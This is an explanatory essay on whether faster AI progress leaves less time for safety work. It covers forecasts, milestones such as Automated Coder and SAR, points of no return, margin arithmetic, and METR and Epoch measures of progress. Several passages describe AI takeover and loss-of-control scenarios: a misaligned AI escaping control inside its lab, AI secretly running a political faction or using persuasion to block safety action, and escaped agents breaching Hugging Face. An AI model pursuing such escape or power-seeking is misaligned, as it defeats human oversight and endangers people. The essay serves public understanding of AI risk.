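# Does faster AI progress leave less time for safety action? How forecasters reason about it

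## The argument that time is running out

The argument that time for AI safety is running out depends on how fast artificial intelligence gains new abilities compared with how fast people can prepare for them. Narrowly defined, AI safety is the technical work of making AI systems do what their makers intend, but in this debate the term usually also covers security at AI companies, laws, and agreements between states. The argument reached a mass audience in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic. Coxon posted that Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Prospect's sceptical essay *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) opens with that quotation.

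People who say that time is short rarely set out every step. In full, the argument runs:

1. AI capability is rising fast, and the rise may itself be speeding up. This is an empirical claim.
2. AI will therefore reach a dangerous milestone soon. This is a forecast.
3. Safety measures take time, and that time does not shrink as fast as AI improves. This is an empirical claim about measures people already know how to take, and a forecast about any that AI itself may help with.
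4. So the time in which action can work is running out. This is a forecast, and it follows only if 2 and 3 both hold.
5. Because anyone can see how fast AI is improving, the public should be readier to heed warnings. This says what people ought to do.
6. So people should act, and warn others, now. This too says what people ought to do.

A near milestone does not establish premise 4 by itself. If AI tools speed up safety research as much as they speed up everything else inside an AI company, both the milestone and the safeguards will come sooner. Showing that time is running out therefore requires showing that the safeguards lag, and the lag will presumably be different for software and for a treaty.

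Premise 5 is a claim about how people should react to fast progress, not a prediction. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, a writer on AI safety who used to work at the UK AI Security Institute, expressed it briefly in an interview with Shapira (2026), *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* She said it "should be profoundly weird to people" that a phone can talk back in fluent English, yet people got over it very quickly. Whether speed makes people listen is an empirical question. The Prospect essay touches on this question when it discusses Coxon's warning, which was not new, since the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published a book on the danger in 2014. The essayist suggests that Coxon's posts were perhaps a last straw after growing unease about the rate of advance, but that is a guess about one episode.

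Premise 6 depends on two further assumptions that its defenders mostly leave unstated. The first is that some feasible action would help, and the second is the value judgement that avoiding the harm is worth the downsides of the precaution. Someone could accept every factual claim on the list and still reject the conclusion by denying either assumption, as one of the earliest writers on the subject nearly did.

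### Forecasting a date

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated milestone. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord uses the milestone of AI that could take over the world if its aims went wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Other forecasters ask when AI could do nearly every job that people now do remotely. Two people can therefore name different years without disagreeing, because they may be forecasting different milestones.

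A careful forecaster also spreads probability across all the years in which the milestone might arrive, rather than naming one year, and reserves some for the far future or for never. The result is a probability distribution over dates. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have reached the milestone.

Ord's main example comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid progress. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo published a distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely single year was 2028, but Kokotajlo put the chance of reaching the milestone by then at only 27%. The median was 2030. The middle 80% of the probability ran from 2027 to some time after 2050, with a 10% chance of a still later date. The distribution is skewed, with probability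 concentrated in the early years and a long tail of later ones, because the milestone cannot arrive before today but nothing limits how late it may be. Ord also divided the distribution by American presidential term, with 28% in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, and 24% beyond that.

Kokotajlo has since moved these dates much closer. Most published forecasts have the same lopsided shape, though, and so does Ord's own, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. No single number sums up such a curve. Ord complains that a listener who hears "four years" will take it to mean roughly three to five, when the forecaster meant that the date could be next year or a generation away.

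This matters for premise 2 because "soon" can be read in two ways. The strong reading is that the milestone will probably arrive within a few years, and the weak reading is that the chance of this is too large to ignore. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement over timelines comes from people describing different parts of the same probability distribution. Some talk about the early years because so much would be at stake in them, while others talk about the later years because they are more probable. Both descriptions fit Ord's own distribution. The weak reading is far easier to defend and may be all that a case for early preparation needs, but it does not justify telling the public that the dangerous date is near.

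### Pace, acceleration and self-improvement

In premise 1, pace means how much AI capability rises per year on some stated measure, and acceleration means an increase in that pace. Progress can be fast without accelerating, and the difference matters a lot to a forecaster. If AI gains a steady 10 points a year on an invented scale, it takes 15 years to reach a dangerous milestone 150 points away. If the gain starts at 10 points and doubles every year, the yearly gains are 10, 20, 40 and 80 points, and AI reaches the milestone in 4 years. The first year looks identical in both cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, who covers AI in the newsletter thezvi, made the same point in November 2026, saying that on an exponential, a small change in how fast things accelerate can shift the date dramatically.

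The main reason to expect acceleration is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of the AI systems that follow them. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of Ord's views, describes two versions. In the older one, developed by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a single program repeatedly rewrites its own source code and becomes superintelligent before anyone can step in. The version people discuss today is a gradual process in which thousands of researchers and AI systems work together inside a company. The AI does the coding and simple experiments first and may take over more of the research later.

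If a program can transform itself before humans can intervene, all preparation has to happen beforehand. Gradual self-improvement should leave people some time to see progress speed up, and perhaps to respond. It could also stall at more points. Ord points out that research includes choosing which experiments to run and inventing new designs, so automating coding may not remove the bottleneck. He adds that progress could flatten even if AI took over all research skills.

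Nobody has a firm estimate of how quickly such a loop would run. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated the time between AI that can handle nine in ten knowledge-work jobs and AI that clearly outclasses the greatest human minds in nine in ten fields. He gave a 25% chance that the gap would last less than a year and a 25% chance that it would last ten years or more.

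### From decades to months

The idea of self-improving machines is older than the worry about running out of time. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. He thought this would end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, so the important task was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

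Good gave a rough date, predicting that such a machine would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. But Good also held that human survival depended on building it early. Unlike those who argue today that time is running out, Good saw the danger in building it too late.

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was gloomier. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) extrapolated from the steady improvement of computer hardware and expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. A colleague had pointed out that enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge specified that a date before 2005 or after 2030 would be a surprise. Vinge considered human extinction possible, but the essay does not call for the work to stop. Vinge thought competition would drive it forward even if every government understood the threat and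 was terrified of it, and that people could at best influence the conditions in which greater-than-human intelligence began. This position keeps premise 2 but drops most of premise 6.

Good's date passed without the machine he predicted, and Vinge's window has about four years left. Both expected the event within a few decades of writing, but neither argued that safety work needed a head start.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, described that later argument in her essay "'Long' timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short" (*Rising Tide*, April 2025), which looks back at the debate before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Toner recalls that people with "short timelines" thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI in perhaps 10 or 20 years. Even this was a bold claim, and one 2016 post took 8,500 words to argue that the chance of such systems by 2036 was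 above 10%. People with "long timelines" replied that nothing pointed to such systems in, say, the next 30 years, and that people should focus on present problems such as bias and surveillance.

Premise 3 explains why a milestone 10 or 20 years away still seemed urgent. Safety research, international agreement on which systems are too dangerous to build, and security good enough to keep adversaries from stealing them might each take years or decades, so the work had to begin at once. Toner calls this a sensible debate. It was, because a person who rejected the date could see exactly what followed from rejecting it.

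By 2025, according to Ord's summary of Toner's essay, many defenders of "long" timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, a span that used to count as short. The old case for starting early therefore applies even on the cautious forecasts. It has also become harder to act on. Twenty years is enough time to found a research field and let it mature, but people who expect human-level AI in two years have to work with what already exists.

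Toner was describing the timelines of a particular group of people. A reader of Toner's post on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that timelines had shortened in tech circles, and described asking a roomful of computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them. They laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". Their confidence now looks misplaced. In November 2026, Mother Jones described frontier models as already superhuman at mathematics and parts of theoretical physics. But the story still supports the reader's narrower point that forecasts can change a lot within one community while people outside it, including experts, hardly notice.

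### The voices of November 2026

In November 2026 several forecasters began to describe the time left in months, largely because the research group METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. The most prominent warning came from Paul Christiano, who co-invented a standard method for training chatbots, has led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a public lecture, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", some of it in the next 6 to 12 months, and called for an immediate response (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

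Christiano acknowledged that any figure for the probability of a takeover is a subjective opinion, because no quantitative model yields one and there are no similar past events to compare it with. The figures Christiano gave are also less extreme than the headlines. In an interview that Mowshowitz summarises in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if development does not slow. That is a startlingly high probability for the weak reading of "soon", though Christiano still thought it about twice as likely that the year would pass without superintelligence.

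The most extreme dates are a minority view even among people who work on AI risk. After quoting Christiano and Kokotajlo, Mother Jones called the idea of a government being overthrown within six months an outlier, and reported that the consensus in the AI safety community puts such risks a few years away. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility and wants more time to prepare for it, but he worried on thezvi that some people were overreacting and treating 2027 as the baseline.

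Sceptics dispute a different step in the argument, that new AI capabilities will quickly change society. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, compares AI with electricity and accepts that AI will transform society. But he told Mounk in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026) that so much has to go right between a new capability and its effects that those effects will arrive "over a period of decades, not months or years". Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit the transformation more than AI's capabilities will.

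This is a strong objection if the milestone is a change in the economy, since firms and professions do reorganise slowly. It is weaker against Christiano's fear, because an AI that escapes control inside the company that built it would not depend on hospitals and law firms adopting it. Narayanan counts existential threats among the effects that bottlenecks will delay, so he and Christiano do disagree, mainly about how much an AI system would need from the outside world before it could do irreversible harm. The sceptics' main point, that institutions change slowly, also supports premise 3 of the argument they oppose, that institutions will be slow to adopt safeguards. Kapoor and colleagues themselves want serious institutional reform and call resilience the most neglected defence.

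Others think time is short for reasons that don't depend on an AI takeover. The forecasting newsletter Telling the Future does not accept that there is a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, and claims no knowledge of whether a singularity is approaching. But it argues that society is nowhere near ready for large numbers of capable AI agents in the next few years. It warns that a stronger version of a recent attack, in which escaped agents broke into the AI repository Hugging Face, could have compromised the banking system. The time to prepare for that danger runs out when such agents become capable and common enough to do the damage, which could happen well before any machine is smarter than its makers.

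## Time until what: milestones, lead times and the point of no return

People who say time is short have different events in mind. Some mean the first appearance of a new AI ability inside a company. Others mean the point when humans can no longer change course, which could come years before or after that ability. Forecasters can work out how much time is left for a law or a research programme only after choosing the event it must be ready for.

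### What AI can do

Some of the most precise definitions come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of how AI might automate its own development. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) say a company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The model also requires that an Automated Coder, if placed in a company today, could match the output of all its human coders working without AI while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. Without that limit, an AI could qualify by using all the chips the company needs for its experiments.

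AI research includes both coding and deciding which experiments are worth running and what to learn from them, a skill that forecasters call research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) can do all the coding and has the research taste of the best human researcher, so it could take over the whole job of improving AI software. Despite the name, its taste doesn't have to be better than the best human's. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes a SAR as AI good enough that the company would rather fire its human researchers and rely on automated ones than have a team of the world's best researchers with no AI.

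A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can match or beat the best human specialists at almost any kind of mental work, including work unrelated to AI. To make this testable, the AI Futures Project imagines giving the AI the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It counts as a TED-AI if it could then fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It only has to be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once, using half of the country's AI computing power.

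These milestones could come close together or far apart. Lifland and colleagues expect SAR in 2027 and put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%, so they think TED-AI may follow SAR within months. But in some runs of the model, self-improvement stalls after SAR, and AI improves little until more computing power is available.

Toby Ord's forecast is for the arrival of transformative AI, by which he means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is already doubling the rate of technological progress. Ord says in the Forethought essay that he chose this milestone because it matters most for planning. People mostly want their plans to produce results before it, since anything that matures later will probably face severe disruption.

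When Ord's Forethought essay appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that people would argue for years about whether AI "could take over". Ord agreed that the definition is vague but would not replace it with a measurable one. He wants to know the deadline for either solving alignment, which means making AI pursue the aims its makers intend, or pausing AI development. A forecaster who predicts when AI could do 99% of remote jobs still has to work out how that date relates to the deadline. The forecast may also depend on whether the law reserves the last 1% of jobs for humans, which doesn't affect the danger.

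Precise wording doesn't guarantee a considered answer either. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey in which AI academics gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans in every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Machines that can beat people at every task could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close. Much of the 69-year gap probably comes from how people react to a question's wording.

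### From ability to use

AI may be able to do a job years before it is used for it. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls this delay the diffusion gap. He measures it from the first AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to the time when AI does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap will be under 3 years and a 50% chance that it will be under 10.

Personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being present in most of them. AI has so far spread faster, so Alexander halves the figure to about 10 years. The delay could be much shorter, because a company that adopts computers has to hire specialists to run them, while a sufficiently capable AI could install itself and train the staff. Regulation could make it longer, but Alexander notes that regulators have delayed even Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, by only about five years.

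Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the wait to last decades. In AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, they write that firms must first develop useful products, retrain workers and reorganise themselves.

Because of the diffusion gap, two forecasters can name different years and still agree. Alexander's median date for AI that can do 90% of knowledge work is 2034. Adding his median gap of ten years gives about 2044 for AI that actually does half of it, though medians do not strictly add up. Someone who says 2034 and someone who says 2044 may therefore hold the same view, if the first is dating the ability and the second its use.

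Alexander's median estimate is also that AI will outclass the greatest human minds four years after it can do most knowledge work. By his estimates, AI will probably be smarter than any human before ordinary offices have finished adopting human-level AI. People who wait for mass automation before taking the danger seriously may therefore wait too long.

Some forecasters define their milestone by economic growth. In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo quotes the forecaster Ajeya Cotra's definition of transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times faster if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Because the definition assumes this adoption, software could meet it years before the growth appeared in economic statistics.

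Kokotajlo argues that economic growth is a poor guide to danger from AI, because the two may depend on different AI abilities and follow them after different delays. To speed up the whole economy, firms must design new products, build factories and push aside established competitors, and AI must become cheaper than the workers it replaces. But an AI that secretly ran a political faction could be worth having even if it cost a million dollars a day. Kokotajlo cites European colonialism as a historical parallel. By 1700 European powers dominated the world's oceans and ruled most of the Americas, yet world economic growth did not really pick up until about 1850.

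Kokotajlo admits that the parallel is far from perfect and that the danger could just as easily come years after growth speeds up. But his argument still refutes the common inference that transformative AI must be at least five years away because otherwise it would already be adding to growth.

### The point of no return

When planning how to prevent an AI takeover, the date that matters is the point of no return, when the people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so. This may come years before a visible takeover, which Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) describes as AIs being firmly in political control, ordering people about and monopolising violence.

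Kokotajlo gives three examples of how this could happen before any takeover:

- A company has built a superhuman AI and keeps it contained, but nobody knows how to align it. Rivals will soon release their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger.
- Weaker AIs have spread through the economy and are improving much faster than safety techniques. They make so much money that attempts to slow them down fail politically.
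- AI is still unimpressive at everything except persuasion, but propaganda has damaged public debate so badly that governments and AI companies cannot take the risk seriously.

In the last two cases, the point of no return comes before SAR or TED-AI, so anyone relying on even an accurate forecast of either milestone would think they had more time to act than they do.

Alexander's definition is narrower. He places the point of no return where humans would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, either because it could do so at once or because it controlled so much of the government and the economy that humans could no longer coordinate to change direction. He gives a 25% chance that this point will come less than 3 years after AI can do most knowledge work, a 50% chance that it will come within 10 years, and a 75% chance within 50. Alexander describes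 these figures as a hand-wavey combination of his other guesses, so they are better evidence of his uncertainty than of the timing. He agrees with Kokotajlo that superhuman persuasion could bring the date forward.

The point of no return also depends on how quickly people can act. Suppose a dangerous system will go into operation in 18 months. The point of no return passed 18 months ago for a treaty that takes three years to negotiate, but it is still more than a year away for an emergency order that a government can issue in a week. People who disagree about whether it is too late may have different remedies in mind.

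*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes measuring the time until a still later milestone, an AI population that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra thinks this could plausibly happen within five to ten years, and offers it as a clearer target than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose name for AI that can do almost anything a person can. It also seems to be a precondition for AIs to wipe out humanity and carry on alone. But in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra calls it "a pretty late milestone" and expects weaker versions, such as ones based on how many people a given AI population still needs to keep it going, to be more useful for policy.

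### The arithmetic of time left

Once a forecaster has chosen a milestone, two quantities determine how far away it is. One is the distance D between what AI can do now and what the milestone requires, in points on some index of capability. The other is the pace r, in points per year. If the pace stays steady, the time left T is

T = D / r

If the pace itself grows exponentially at a rate g, then after t years it has risen to r·e^(gt). Adding up the progress over T years gives (r/g)(e^(gT) − 1) points. Setting this equal to D and solving for T gives

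T = (1/g) ln(1 + gD/r)

When g is close to zero, this reduces to D/r. A pace that doubles every year corresponds to g = ln 2, or about 0.69.

The table uses an invented milestone 40 points away on an index like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. It also shows what happens if the true distance is 80 points, and whether a law that takes two years to pass and enforce would be ready in time.

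| Pace | Time left, 40 points | Time to spare for a two-year law, 40 points | Time left, 80 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year, steady | 2.9 years | +0.9 years | 5.7 years |
| 28 points a year, steady | 1.4 years | −0.6 years | 2.9 years |
| 28 points a year, doubling yearly | 1.0 years | −1.0 years | 1.6 years |

The distance matters as much as the pace, though most public argument is about the pace. Both formulas contain D and r only as the ratio D/r, so overestimating the distance by a factor of two has the same effect as underestimating the pace by a factor of two. If a forecaster knows that the pace is a steady 28 points a year but knows only that the distance is between 20 and 80 points, the time left could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.9 years.

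The distance is also harder to measure than the pace. Researchers can track the pace from one AI model to the next, but nobody has yet seen an AI at the milestone, so they have to guess where it lies on the scale. Kokotajlo made such a guess for the Automated Coder using time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated success rate. At first he thought an Automated Coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that he cut this to one year in early 2026 because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also estimated that time horizons were doubling every four months. At that rate, going from one year to three takes a little over six months, so the lower requirement alone would bring the milestone about six months closer.

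When progress accelerates, an error in the estimated distance to a milestone changes the forecast date less. At a steady 28 points a year, an extra 40 points adds 1.4 years. If the pace doubles every year, the same 40 points adds only about 0.6 years, because AI covers the later points much faster. A forecaster who is confident of strong acceleration can therefore use a rough estimate of where the milestone lies, but the date then depends heavily on g.

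### Lead time and margin

A safety measure's lead time, L, is the time from the decision to start it until it works. Its margin is T − L, the time to spare if people start today. A positive margin is also the longest they can wait before starting.

In the example, doubling the pace from 14 to 28 points a year halves the time left, but the law still takes two years. Its margin drops from 0.9 years to −0.6, so it arrives too late. The break-even pace is D/L, or 20 points a year.

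Even when the margin stays positive, doubling the pace more than halves it. If the old margin is M and the lead time is L, the new margin is M/2 − L/2. A measure that takes one year would see its margin fall from 1.9 years to 0.4, a loss of more than three-quarters. Slower measures lose a larger share of their margin. This assumes that the lead time stays fixed. If faster AI also halved the lead time, the margin would only halve.

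Climate scientists Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019) make a similar comparison in *Climate tipping points*, where they define urgency as the time needed to react divided by the time left to avoid a bad outcome. If the ratio is above 1, they write, "we have lost control". The ratio is above 1 exactly when the margin is negative. They thought the time left to prevent some tipping points might already be close to zero, while reaching net zero emissions would take at least 30 years. But they argued that people might still control how quickly the damage built up. Similarly, when the margin for one safety measure is negative, a quicker or more modest measure might still help.

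D, r, g and L are all uncertain, so the margin should be a probability distribution, like the forecast it comes from. The useful number is the chance that the margin is positive. A law whose median margin is negative may still have a 40% chance of arriving in time, and that could be reason enough to pass it.

### When the countdown misleads

The calculation assumes that the danger arrives with the milestone, but some dangers need much less capable AI. Kokotajlo suggested that a company dismissive of AI risk might use quite limited AI tools to win the public argument over safety, which could bring about a point of no return without any AI having aims of its own. He also thought that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, though none could yet speed up the world economy. Suppose a harm needs only 20 of the 40 points in the example. At 14 points a year it arrives in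 1.4 years, so the two-year law comes 0.6 years too late, instead of with 0.9 years to spare. Each harm therefore needs its own estimate, and the milestone that attracts the most attention may be the wrong one for most harms.

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and count down to a harmless milestone, and Kapoor and Narayanan think AGI is an example. They distinguish an AI's capability, meaning the tasks it can solve, from its power to change the world, which depends on what people allow it to do. They argue that people can choose to keep AI under human oversight however capable it becomes, and that commercial incentives backed by regulation will push companies to do so. They therefore reject the idea that there is a critical point beyond which humans cannot stay in control.

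This objection is stronger against AGI than against SAR. By definition, a company with a SAR would rather rely on it than on the world's best human researchers, so it has a strong motive to let it build the next AI. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align such a system, and that using a misaligned one to build its successors would leave humanity in an extremely bad position. A company could still keep people in charge of its automated researchers, so the disagreement is largely about whether it would accept the delay while its rivals raced ahead. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that recursive self-improvement might be possible and want early-warning systems for it.

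People might also lose control of AI too gradually for anyone to date the loss. Kokotajlo accepted in 2020 that people could lose influence over several years, and that the process might already have begun. *AI timelines and points of no return*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a "soft" point of no return, when humans could still switch the AI systems off but governments no longer have the will to do it. A reader objected that political will comes and goes, so governments that lack it now could regain it later. The author replied that the term applies only when AI interests have captured institutions so thoroughly that no independent will to govern remains. That answers the objection but makes the term nearly useless as a warning, because nobody could tell at the time whether the will had gone for good.

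A gradual loss provides no single T to put into the formula, so a planner would have to ask how much each year of delay weakens a measure. If a law would halve the risk when passed this year but cut it by only a tenth when passed in three years, waiting those three years would lose most of the law's benefit, even though no deadline was missed.

Some thresholds are also hard to recognise until well after they are crossed. Kapoor and Narayanan contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose builders could not miss the explosion. They conclude that people can identify AGI only in retrospect, because what matters is its effect on the world, which depends on what people later do with it. Ord compares the problem to hikers climbing into a cloud. The mist thickens gradually and nobody can say when they entered it, but it still made sense to plan for the cloud in the valley and bring ropes. He thinks AI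 is already in the mist, and mentions a *Nature* article from February 2026 that argued existing systems count as AGI.

Precise definitions only partly solve this. The tests for the Automated Coder and SAR depend on whether a company would keep its staff or its AI if it had to choose, and no company is likely to dismiss its staff just to run the test. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as estimates of how much AI is speeding up a company's research.

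A government that waits for such a sign before acting gives up most of the time it had. Its margin is no longer T − L, because it starts work only when the sign appears. If the sign comes one year before the danger and the law takes two years, the law will be a year late, whether the danger was three years away or thirty.

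## How progress is measured, and whether it is accelerating

Any estimate of the time left before a milestone needs a figure for the pace of AI progress. People outside the AI companies mostly get this figure from two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. Both show very fast progress. It is harder to tell from public models whether progress is accelerating. The best evidence of acceleration comes from inside one company, which has kept most of it secret.

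### The time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon, which rates an AI by the length of task it can complete, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR describes the current procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Contractors with about five years' experience on average attempt more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful contractors' times as the task's length, t. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve can be written as

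p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80%, which equals h / 4^(1/β). For an AI with a 50% horizon of four hours, the 80% horizon is one hour if β is 1 and 15 minutes if β is 0.5.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI can work alone. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so the odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

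In the 2025 paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, or grown a little more than threefold a year, and that growth might have sped up since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the newer rate at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. It had not slowed by 20 November, when METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is still about tenfold a year. By this measure, progress sped up around 2024 and has continued at a roughly steady rate since.

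Individual measurements are much less certain than the trend. When METR (2026) revised its set of tasks in January, few of them were still too hard for the latest models, and METR later warned that any horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported an interval from 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The top is nearly four doublings above the bottom, or more than a year of progress at the current rate. The November update added much longer tasks.

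It is also unclear how well the tasks represent real work. They are self-contained, and a computer can score them. The contractors started with no background knowledge, so METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin adds that the tasks involve no other people or agents, that mistakes rarely have consequences, and that the tasks seldom require careful use of limited resources. Witkin concludes that the graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR's own work supports part of this criticism. When METR (2025) ran an agent on a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a human review.

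Witkin's criticism is stronger against the level of the horizon than against its growth, since METR has found similar exponential trends in other domains, starting from different levels. Tasks that require judgement may not follow the same trend. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tests. In one, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both skills are close to the research taste that a Superhuman AI Researcher would need.

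METR has also tried measuring research ability in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* explains the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget, and the human is cheaper above it. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the six, made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Other models have since overtaken both, so the study is more useful for its method than for what it shows about AI today.

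### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is useful only for a while. Once every model scores close to 100%, it can no longer separate them, and a benchmark hard enough to replace it may give older models a zero. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by estimating the difficulty of the benchmarks and the ability of the models together. Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is roughly

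score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. It then finds the values that best fit all the known scores. This lets Epoch compare two models that never took the same test. Only the difference C − D affects the score, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

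Epoch estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. *The Real World vs the Graphs*, by the writer Ramez Naam, mentions a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 14 points a year would double the horizon every 4.3 months, which is close to what METR measures. The agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but both measures rely mainly on tasks with checkable answers, so they would share any error this causes.

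*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic problem, which is that nobody has shown that one point on an index of AI capability is always the same amount of improvement. One degree Celsius, by contrast, is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. Without equal units, a higher score shows that one model is better than another but not by how much, so the scores can't support a claim that progress has doubled in speed.

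This is a serious objection to any exact figure for acceleration, but a weaker objection to the claim that the trend changed suddenly. If the scale were stretched at the top, the line would bend gradually, and it would do so for every company whose models reached those scores. A sharp turn at one date in one company's results needs another explanation, though its size would still be hard to interpret.

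Revenue avoids the problem of test design, but combined revenue across companies can mislead. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total sped up as Anthropic's share of it rose, even if neither company was growing faster.

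### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up AI development at Anthropic. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on computing power and the efficiency of its training methods, counts of staff and code, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes much of their report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

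The main public finding is based on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered the other evidence and judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

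The unreleased models affect this result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos, a much larger model that Anthropic announced in spring, and otherwise no change in pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the estimate Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, based on earlier data, was 1.7. Adding the newer models raised it to 1.9.

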